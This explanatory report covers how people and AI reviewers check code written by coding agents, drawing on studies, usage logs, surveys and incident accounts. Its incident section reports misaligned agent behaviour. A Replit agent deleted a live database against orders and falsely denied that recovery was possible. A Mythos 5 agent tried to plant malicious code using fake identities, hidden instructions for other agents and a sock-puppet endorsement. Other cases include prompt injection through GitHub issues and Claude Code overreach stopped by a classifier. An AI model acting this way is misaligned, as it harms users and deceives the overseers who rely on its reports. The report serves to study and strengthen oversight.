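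*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found an AI review on 8.8% of 2.83 million agent-written pull requests, compared with about 35% in the popular repositories Duma studied. The paper describes its counts as lower bounds because its method misses reviewers that leave no recognisable signature. Of the pull requests with an AI review, 84% were reviewed by the same product that wrote the change. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the writer may miss the same errors, but the records identify only the product.

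### A company that set out to double its output

Public projects may be a poor guide to companies, where colleagues are paid to review one another's work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The paper uses the company's records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of new pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label.

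| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| At least one AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before the target but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Based on the table's percentages, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review before the target. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every earlier 100, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review.

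People also commented on more pull requests, about 65, up from 39, but there were more reviewers too. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number of silent approvals roughly doubled.

These figures show how much Duma's definition matters. Counting only comments would have put human review at this company at 39% before the target instead of 89%. The records can't distinguish a silent approval given after careful reading from one given after a glance.

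As in Duma's study, authorship made little difference to whether a person reviewed a pull request. After adjusting for size, a developer's AI-labelled pull requests were as likely to get a human review as her other pull requests from the same month. Review became less common for everyone's pull requests as the total number grew.

When people did review AI-labelled changes, the time from the first human review to merge or closure was about 20% longer than for the same developer's other changes of similar size, and people wrote about 9% more comments. The AI-labelled changes didn't go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that the extra time wasn't spent reworking the code.

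*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's. It suggests this may be because agents get smaller, better-defined tasks. A simple average also includes requests that someone merged without review, which are bound to be quick. Even so, requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than people's did.

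Waiting times across the company fell in 2026 because more changes skipped written human review, not because people reviewed faster. Before the rise in volume, 90% of the changes with a written human review were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Late in the study, the company also began to let some changes through with an AI review and automatic approval, much as projects can now do with Copilot.

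### What a flat revert rate can show

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests than before. If reviewers had let many more serious bugs through, that share should have risen. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is reasonable evidence against a rise in obvious failures, such as a change that stops customers from logging in, because someone will notice those whether or not anyone reviewed the change.

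The revert rate is a much weaker measure of errors that are hard to notice. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty, and people notice and revert half of these, so the revert rate is 2%. Later, 5% of changes are faulty, but people notice and revert only 40% of these because they read less of the code. The revert rate is still 2%, but the share of changes with an unnoticed fault has risen from 2% to 3%. If there are also 3.1 times as many changes, the number with an unnoticed fault is more than four times as high.

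A fault may not lead to a revert even when someone notices it. If a customer in Tokyo complained about her invoices, a developer would probably fix the date function and keep the rest of the change.

He and colleagues therefore also looked at later bug fixes. In the week after an AI-labelled change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so these developers seem to have been busier in general. The researchers didn't know which files each change touched, so they couldn't tell whether a fix repaired the earlier change.

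The flat merge rate is even weaker evidence, because a project can keep merging the same share of changes while their quality falls if it approves them more readily.

### Later defects in merged agent code

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) links merged changes to later repairs more directly. It compares 6,774 merged agent pull requests from AIDev with human ones in the same repositories. The odds that an agent's change later needed a fix were 1.62 times the odds for a person's. If 10% of people's changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of agents' changes would.

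The same agent that made the change wrote 69.6% of the fixes. This may explain part of the difference, since a team may fix small faults more readily when it can hand the work to an agent. Equally small faults in a person's code might stay there because nobody has time to fix them.

At the time of the merge, changes that later needed a fix looked much like the others. Within a repository, the clearest sign that a change would need a fix was the number of commits in its pull request. A team would therefore find it hard to tell which changes need careful review, though a pull request with unusually many commits may deserve a closer look.

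The results for reverts differ here too. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), people reverted 10.5% of 267 merged Claude Code changes within 90 days. The odds of a revert were 0.90 times those for human changes, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.36, so the data are consistent with a rate moderately lower or higher than the human one. The two studies' results are compatible if teams usually repair agents' code instead of removing it.

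The same paper searched the added code for "security smells", patterns that often indicate a weakness. Code from each of the five agents had about as many smells per line as people's code, though an agent that writes more code would still add more smells in total. Smells aren't confirmed vulnerabilities, and a search for known patterns would miss a flaw such as a new way around a login check.

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used SonarQube, a program that checks code against fixed rules, to examine merged bug fixes written by agents. Higher acceptance rates and faster merges weren't consistently associated with fewer problems in the code.

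None of these studies traces merged agent code to an outage or an exploited vulnerability. They would be especially likely to miss a malicious change, because a later fix appears in the data only if someone has found the fault.

### What reviewers ask for and what they turn down

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners how they review changes written mainly by people and changes written mainly by AI. Of these practitioners, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

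Respondents most often felt ready to approve a person's change because tests covered the risky behaviour (41%, compared with 24% for AI-written changes). They most often felt ready to approve an AI-written change because they had reasoned through the critical cases themselves (55%, compared with 29% for people's changes). They were more likely to run or inspect the tests when AI had written the code, but less willing to treat them as sufficient. An agent's tests can repeat the mistake in its code. For example, if the code treats every customer as being in London, the tests may check only London.

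Of the respondents, 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they couldn't verify part of it in the time they had, compared with 19% for a human-written change. If ownership was unclear, 29% said they would stop reviewing an AI-written change and ask for more information, twice the share for a human-written one. Reviewers wanted someone who could explain the code and would maintain it.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports more answers from the same respondents. Two thirds wanted the tests to pass before they would start reviewing an AI-written change. These were the most common reasons to postpone or skip one:

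- a vague or generic description written by AI (65%)
- a very large change that the author hadn't divided into clear parts (51%)
- no tests, although the program's behaviour changed (51%)
- unfamiliar code without context or reasons (46%)
- failing tests that nobody had tried to fix (40%)

Their caution varied with the type of change. The table shows the share who were likely to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated checks.

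| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simple clean-up | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Restructuring that shouldn't affect behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Performance | 23% | 12% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The drop was largest for restructuring code, where a reviewer has to trust that nothing else has changed. The real differences may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about further explanation from a person.

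Some of the same reasons appear in records of actual rejections. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 pull requests in which agents tried to fix something, and identified 12 causes of failure among those that people closed without merging. Failing tests and incomplete fixes were common, but timing and the project's workflow also played a part. A rejection therefore doesn't always mean that a reviewer found a fault, so a tool's merge rate doesn't measure how many errors people catch.

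Survey respondents described reviewing carefully, which is hard to reconcile with the silent approvals and missing reviews in the records. One possible reason is that the survey missed many people who approve silently or don't review at all, since the researchers recruited partly from people who had posted at least one review comment in projects with agent-written changes. Respondents may also have described the review they would like to do rather than the one they have time for.

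Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and others, who told 385 developers that a proposed code revision came from either a person or AI. The stated source had no clear effect on whether developers accepted the revision, but they were more likely to accept a wrong one when the code was more complex.

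## How developers approve actions in practice: usage logs and surveys

GitHub's public records show who reviewed a pull request, but not how a developer answered the agent's permission prompts. Evidence on those answers comes from usage logs, which the agents' makers hold, and from surveys in which developers describe their own habits. All the logs discussed here come from Anthropic, which uses them to argue for its own product.

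### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. It took the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through without reading, though it acknowledged that most prompts probably concern safe commands.

If few commands should be refused, even careful users will approve nearly all of them. Suppose two developers each answer 1,000 prompts, ten of them for harmful commands. One refuses all ten, plus 20 harmless commands because she would rather do the work another way. The other refuses one of the ten and 29 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of the prompts, but the first developer's catch rate is 100% and the second's is 10%.

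Probably few actions deserve a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by customers' agents built on its models appeared irreversible. Claude judged which actions were irreversible, and about half the actions came from fields other than software, so the figure is only a rough guide to the actions a coding agent asks developers to approve.

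Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which commands were dangerous, as the researchers did in the experiment with 1,053 testers. That experiment is therefore much better evidence of inattention than the 97% figure.

An earlier Anthropic post reported a 93% approval rate, so refusals seem to have fallen from 7% of prompts to 3%. Anthropic doesn't explain the change, but users may have become less careful, or newer models may make fewer requests worth refusing.

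### Why users reject more plans

A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so a user can compare it with what she asked for. If the plan for the invoice bug includes replacing the whole date library, she can object without understanding the commands.

But the 39% doesn't measure the share of errors that users catch either, because a user may reject a sound plan when she wants to add a step or has changed her mind. People who ask for a plan probably expect to revise it.

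The two rates also count different things, since a plan covers a whole task and a prompt covers only one step. If a task produces 16 prompts and users refuse 3% of them at random, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Refusals probably cluster in a few sessions, which would make the real chance lower, but the share of tasks in which users refuse at least one prompt may still be higher than 3%.

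The contrast shows that Claude Code's users don't approve every dialog they see. It is also consistent with the idea that people judge an agent's aims more easily than its commands, but establishing that would require an experiment in which the same people review both kinds of request, with known faults in each.

### Rules and modes that remove the prompt

Many commands run without an approval prompt because users have configured Claude Code to allow them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a standing rule allowing some shell commands, and Anthropic reported that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

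Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. It treats the two as nearly equivalent, since a Python program can also delete files or send data. The wording doesn't make clear whether both percentages refer to all active users. If they do, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that lets the agent run any code.

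Anthropic says that many users set up such rules for convenience. A developer who has approved the invoice tests ten times may write a rule that allows Python commands, with only those tests in mind. That rule also covers any Python script the agent writes later. A rule for the exact test command would be safer, although the agent could still edit the files the command runs.

Other users switch the prompts off altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks. 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, but this figure combines people who never see a prompt with people who silenced a single prompt once.

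The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that remain after users have removed many of those they find tiresome. It excludes the commands their rules allow.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions under manual approval and auto mode. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

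Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A severity of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flags. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm, and the system flags all the harmful sessions in both modes. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions in total, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. The system might flag more auto-mode sessions because they run longer. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged or graded in each mode, so readers can't rule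 this out or calculate a margin of error.

Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database may keep the prompts on because the work is dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight may prefer auto mode, which would make auto mode look worse than it is.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of a person's judgement. Standing rules apply in manual mode too, so a harmful command in a "manual" session may have run without a prompt. Removing broad rules would help if most of the harm came through them, but not if people approved the harmful commands themselves, and Anthropic doesn't separate the two cases.

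### From approving to interrupting

Users can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic published figures on this in February 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

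Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures less favourably, as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". These users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the logs don't show whether they watch those turns.

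Some of the increase may not reflect closer supervision. A user who sees prompts can correct the agent by refusing one, but with prompts off she has to interrupt it. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start. The analysis covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before publication had averaged about five a day.

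Interrupting an agent works best when a problem develops slowly, such as when the agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of the invoice program. It works poorly against a single harmful command, because an agent can send a password in a second and half of Claude Code's turns end within about 45 seconds.

People seem to interrupt Claude mostly for reasons other than safety. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons.

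### What developers say about their own approvals

Logs record that someone clicked "approve" but not how closely they read the request. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of action. Of these users, 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review.

The seven kinds included:

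- using the internet, outside services or connected tools
- reading secrets or other sensitive files
- accessing personal, customer, proprietary or regulated data
- changing the configuration of automated jobs, deployment, databases or live systems
- running destructive or privileged commands

Respondents were most likely to say they often approved the first of these without close review (36%) and least likely to say so about reading secrets (21%). So for each kind of action, only a minority said they often did this, despite the 64% figure.

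| Group | Often approve at least one kind without close review |
|---|---|
| All respondents (203) | 64% |
| Carefully review most or all of the agent's code (105) | 61% |
| Other respondents (97) | 67% |
| Know of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents (147) | 70% |
| Report no such incident or concern (46) | 43% |

Developers who reviewed code carefully were only slightly less likely to approve actions without close review, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The sample is too small to show that the two habits are unrelated, but a team can't assume that a developer who reads every diff also reads the approval prompts.

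Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve reading secrets, accessing protected data, changing configuration or running destructive commands without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. That may explain the result for configuration changes, but a diff doesn't show files the agent only reads, so developers who inspect diffs may just be more cautious. The researchers compared many pairs of habits and actions, and one result went in the opposite direction: developers who consulted documentation were more likely to approve access to secrets without close review.

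The gap between people who knew of incidents and those who didn't is larger and harder to explain. It remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it is probably not just that heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more casually. Casual approval may itself lead to incidents. It's also possible that people who notice what goes wrong with agents are more likely to notice and admit their own shortcuts.

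The survey suggests that general awareness of the danger isn't enough to make developers careful, though it can't show that learning about incidents makes anyone less careful. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than others did. A hint about security did help in Braz's experiments, but people received it with the particular code they were about to review.

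### How far to trust the survey

Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 survey submissions. They removed 122 for reasons such as duplicate answers and failed attention checks, 251 because respondents finished in under 13 minutes, and seven after manual review. All 251 fast responses came through social media and referrals, where the survey offered $6 for a valid response. This screening probably removed many people who rushed through the survey for the money, but it may also have removed busy developers who answered honestly. The main results were in the same direction among the 79 respondents from Prolific, a paid survey platform, and the 124 from social media and referrals.

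The respondents weren't a representative sample. Nearly two thirds lived in the United States, and people with strong views about agents may have been more willing to spend half an hour on the questions. Respondents also had to judge their own attention over the past month, and someone who approves prompts out of habit may not remember doing so.

Approving a request without close review isn't necessarily a fault, either, since a developer may recognise at a glance a request to contact a familiar server. The survey also didn't ask about standing rules. A developer who has allowed every shell command sees few such prompts, so she could truthfully report little careless approval even though nobody checks her agent's commands.

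### When developers want the agent to ask

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of respondents said an agent should stop and check in when changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% said it should do so when instructions are ambiguous.

They mostly intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% said they had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. This matches Anthropic's logs, in which users most often interrupted the agent to add context or correct it.

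Risky commands may be a less common reason for intervening partly because they are rare and partly because people don't recognise them as dangerous. A project that based its gates only on the problems people remember correcting would keep its agents closer to what developers intended, but it might fail to gate the most damaging actions.

Respondents tended to want agents to ask them about the kinds of problems they had already experienced. Of those who had intervened because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. Of those who had stopped an agent for doing more than they asked, 59% wanted it to ask them when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others.

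Some of these requests match what agents already ask about. Anthropic found that when Claude stopped itself, it did so 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval before acting. The logs don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments.

When asked what would make them grant agents more autonomy, 59% of respondents who gave a usable answer mentioned limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its mistakes. Only 20% of all respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

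### How much autonomy developers would accept

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 Microsoft developers which parts of their work they did and didn't want AI to handle over the next one to three years. Three language models placed the 1,535 answers on a five-level scale, and two researchers who checked a sample largely agreed with the placements.

In 74% of the answers, the most autonomy the developer would accept was for AI to do the work but wait for explicit approval before it took effect. In another 10%, the developer would let AI go ahead unless they vetoed it, and in 16% they would let it act with minimal human involvement. Developers with more experience of AI accepted more autonomy, as experienced users do in Anthropic's logs. Years of software experience made no clear difference.

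Developers also accepted more autonomy in testing, code review and security than in writing code, but many still wanted the final say. One explained that approving a change "puts my name on it and makes me partially responsible for it". Developers were more willing to let AI decide without requiring their approval when a task was mentally demanding, but the AI's mistakes may also be hard to spot in such tasks.

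In Wu's survey, by contrast, the type of work accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the autonomy developers said they gave their agents, while overall differences between developers accounted for 28%. The results may differ because Wu's respondents described what they did rather than what they would accept, as the Microsoft developers had, and in practice a developer may use one permission mode for everything. This explanation is tentative because the two surveys also used different scales and samples.

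A broader survey of 1,100 people by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow also found that people want to stay involved. Of the respondents, 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) describes this use as mostly monitored, and SecurityBrief's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026) reports that most organisations still limit agents' autonomy.

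These preferences can be consistent with the logs, because a developer can switch off every permission prompt and still insist on reading the finished change before it takes effect. That developer would count among both the Microsoft developers who want explicit approval and the Claude Code users who start without permission prompts.

People may also believe they still have an approval step that their settings have removed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions. A developer with a standing rule that allows all Python programs might sincerely give that answer. If the agent then wrote a Python script that deleted customer records, Claude Code's manual mode would run it without asking her.

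## Incidents in which a gate failed, was missing or held

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live records although its user had told it to change nothing. That case and the five others below all date from 2025 or 2026, and each was described by someone directly involved. The table groups them by what most affected the outcome, although some fit under more than one heading.

| Case | What decided the outcome | Result |
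|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A missing gate | The agent deleted a live database, which the user later recovered |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Excess permission | Malicious code reached users but failed to run |
| Cline, February 2026 | Excess permission | An outsider published a release that installed an unrequested program |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | A person who refused | The malicious code stayed out of the project |
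| Anthropic, disclosed August 2026 | A model that refused | The classifier blocked three harmful actions |
| OpenSSL, early 2026 | A test | The test disproved a false report of a security flaw |

These incidents can't show how often gates fail, because nobody counts the projects with similar settings where nothing went wrong, or the attacks that nobody noticed. Successful checks are even harder to count, because a maintainer who spots a bad change and closes the pull request usually has no reason to write about it. If a gate stops 99 harmful changes and lets one through, the only published report may be about the one it missed.

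Most of the accounts also come from someone with a stake in the story, such as a vendor explaining its own failure or promoting a feature. They are still good evidence that harm can happen in a particular way, and they often show which control would have prevented it.

### A freeze that nothing enforced

Replit lets people build apps by describing them to an agent. Jason Lemkin used it to build an app for SaaStr, his community for people who run software companies. According to SaaStr, the development and live versions of the app shared one database, so the agent had direct access to the live database during development. Lemkin hadn't realised this.

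The only barrier was a "code freeze", an instruction to the agent to stop making changes. Lemkin repeated his instructions many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters, but nothing in Replit's system enforced them.

SaaStr's account mentions no request for approval before the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles. The agent ran the commands after some database queries came back empty. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore an earlier version, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. SaaStr believes the false advice nearly prevented the recovery, so checking the agent's claim mattered as much as anything that happened before the deletion.

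A permission prompt might have saved the database, but only if it had shown which database the command would delete. Lemkin thought the two databases were separate, so he could easily have approved a command to delete "the database".

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and live use, better recovery tools, and a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr points out that a planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze. The separate databases are the stronger fix because they limit what the agent can do even when it ignores an instruction. Replit's documentation describes a later design in which the agent works on the development database and, for most apps, can view live data only through a read-only copy.

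### Permissions that led around the reviewers

Cline makes a coding agent and develops it in a public repository. In December 2025, its team set up a job in which Claude sorted new issues. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands while handling it.

The job's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to issues, but not push code. However, it shared a cache, a store of files that jobs save for reuse, with the nightly job that held the release keys and published new versions. Someone who manipulated Claude through an issue could therefore tamper with the cached files and use them to get the keys.

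Claude could run commands in response to a stranger's issue without anyone's approval. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026, but the team didn't deal with it until he published it on 9 February. The team then removed the job within 30 minutes and began to replace the keys.

One of those keys let its holder publish on npm, a registry from which developers install software. The team deleted the wrong npm key, then checked a management page that showed no active keys. The page didn't list the exposed key, which still worked.

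Eight days later, someone used the key to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for. The release stayed up for about eight hours. Cline compared it with the previous version and found no malicious code. Rizwan attributes the breach to the issue-sorting job, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the thief obtained the key.

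Reviewing pull requests wouldn't have stopped this release, because the attacker never changed the code in the repository. A person asked to approve the nightly publishing job would probably have seen nothing wrong either, since any tampering would have been in the cached files. If the bot could only have returned text for a script to post, a stranger would have had no commands to misuse.

Cline removed its AI issue-sorting jobs and said that any future automation would be read-only and unable to run commands. It also stopped using the cache in publishing jobs and eliminated long-lived npm keys. Staff who replace a key must now test that the old one no longer works instead of relying on a dashboard. Rizwan concludes that letting a model that reads strangers' text run commands in an issue-sorting job is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

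The breach of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, didn't require a model to make a mistake. The assistant's extension for the editor Visual Studio Code had nearly one million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (2025). AWS, Amazon's cloud company, built and tested the extension with its own service, CodeBuild.

CodeBuild can automatically build pull requests from outsiders. AWS (2025) explains that such a build runs the contributor's code, which can then reach anything in the build environment. An attacker used this to extract the token CodeBuild used to access the repository. The token also allowed changes to the repository's code, and AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) acknowledges that this permission was broader than it should have been.

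With that token, the attacker could commit to the repository without persuading anyone to merge a pull request. The next release included the commit automatically. AWS does not describe any step that required a person to read the change before customers received it.

TechRadar dates the commit to 13 July and reports that it contained a prompt and was meant to wipe users' data. AWS distributed the code in version 1.84.0, and a syntax error, rather than a gate at AWS, prevented it from running. According to SC Media, the attacker claimed to have made the code defective on purpose, as a warning.

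In an early public statement, which SC Media quotes, AWS described a potentially unapproved change that someone had "attempted", but also said it had removed the unapproved code and released a new version. In the later version of its bulletin, AWS acknowledges that the malicious code went out with the extension. Someone who relied on the word "attempted" might have counted the incident as a gate that held.

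AWS replaced the token, released a clean version and made it harder to extract tokens from a build's memory. It also advised customers not to build outsiders' pull requests automatically, and suggested a filter that limits automatic builds to trusted users. GitHub gives ordinary runs on outsiders' pull requests a read-only token, which would have prevented the direct commit.

After researchers demonstrated a related weakness in builds of other AWS repositories, AWS (2026) stressed that account filters must match only the accounts a project intends to trust. It audited its open-source projects and found no sign that anyone else had exploited the weakness.

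### The missing case of a person who approved

No one in these six cases read a request for a harmful action and allowed it, but such approvals may not be rare. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the plainly dangerous commands they saw. The sessions Anthropic's safety system flagged may include real examples, but Anthropic doesn't describe them individually.

People may also have little reason to publish this kind of error. A developer who approves a bad command and restores the files from a backup may tell only her colleagues, and someone who approves a command that leaks a password may never learn of the leak.

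Cline's check of its npm keys is the closest match among the six. Someone looked for active keys, found none on the page and accepted the result. Reading the same page more carefully wouldn't have helped. Cline responded by making people test the key itself, which gives them better evidence without requiring more vigilance.

### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the internet to target or deceive people.

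In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 apparently mistook a stranger's open-source project for part of the challenge and tried to add malicious code to it.

The agent could create GitHub accounts, but it couldn't write to the project, so it needed a maintainer to accept its pull request. Nothing at AISI checked the agent's actions as it took them. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network.

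The agent claimed that its pull request fixed a crash, and added that it had reviewed the change and believed it was ready to merge. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, shows that the agent also emailed both maintainers under invented identities and hid instructions in an issue for any coding agent that might read it.

An outsider became suspicious of the code and ran it in an isolated environment. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), relaying Reuters, identifies Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, as the person who warned the maintainer. After the public warning, the agent denied that its change downloaded anything. It then used a second account to endorse the code, timing the comment to look like independent feedback. The maintainer refused the change.

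AISI credits the maintainer with catching the malicious code, but the maintainer also had Demir's warning. The case is therefore good evidence that a person with the right information can withstand pressure to approve, but weaker evidence that a reviewer alone would have noticed the problem. Running the code also gave the outsider evidence that no comment from the agent could provide.

AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". In a project where a model's approval counted towards merging, the agent could have aimed its hidden instructions at that model too.

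The conditions were also unusual. AISI tested the models in configurations that the public can't use, and in some runs a mistake in the task led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the intended limits. AISI notes that the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI ended the runs within an hour of the alert and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents left behind. It is adding tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. These measures restrict the agent before it reaches an outside maintainer, who may not get a warning next time.

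### Three actions that a classifier blocked

A model did the refusing in three incidents that Anthropic describes from its own offices. All three involved Claude Code in auto mode, and none of the harm would have shown in a diff:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models.
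- Someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

Anthropic doesn't describe the limits on Claude's credentials, but its account suggests that the deletions would have worked if the classifier had allowed them.

In auto mode, users saw no prompt before the classifier acted. The classifier blocked the public upload and asked the user what to do next. Anthropic says that in all three cases Claude either found a safer approach or consulted the user.

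Giving the agent a role with fewer permissions could have prevented the third action without requiring a judgement about what the user meant. The first action is harder to prevent with permissions alone, because a developer may have good reasons to let an agent use a public code-sharing site for other work.

Anthropic has since described several additions to auto mode, although it doesn't attribute them to these incidents. The classifier should now never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets or private code outside the company, even at the user's request. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier can also now see whether a project has unsaved changes before it evaluates a command that could discard them. For high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions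 themselves.

These examples show that the classifier can stop serious overreach in real work, but Anthropic chose them to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The same post does not list harmful actions that the classifier allowed.

Anthropic gives a figure from one customer, the payroll software company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But the figure doesn't show how many blocks were correct, and it would be the same if most were false alarms.

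### Ten reviewers and one test

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search for security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypting internet traffic. More than 80 agents were asked to find and assess possible flaws but were not asked to change OpenSSL, so the danger was that a false report would reach the project's maintainers.

False bug reports can do harm. Agarwal notes that curl, a data transfer tool, ended its bug bounty programme after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

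Other agents served as the gate. Ten of them, including a more capable model that acted as arbiter, examined one supposed flaw, and all confirmed it. Anyone deciding whether to report the flaw would have seen a unanimous verdict and a severity score of 5.9 out of 10.

The supposed flaw was that an attacker could send altered messages and learn secret information from differences in OpenSSL's responses. The reviewers assumed that OpenSSL would recover the real encryption key from any altered message that passed a certain formatting check. It would actually recover a wrong key, which would then fail a later check. To the attacker, this failure would look the same as a failed formatting check.

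A separate agent that hadn't seen the earlier discussion compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The finding was false, because both cases with a wrong key returned identical values and an attacker would have had no difference to exploit.

Agarwal writes in places that more than 80 agents endorsed the flaw, but in the detailed account, the whole search used 80 agents and ten specifically confirmed this finding. If each of the ten had a 30% chance of accepting a false finding and they judged independently, all ten would accept it only about once in 170,000 times (0.3¹⁰). More likely, they shared the same mistaken assumption, so the tenth review added almost nothing to the first. Agarwal cites research by Kim and others in which language models agreed with each other about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

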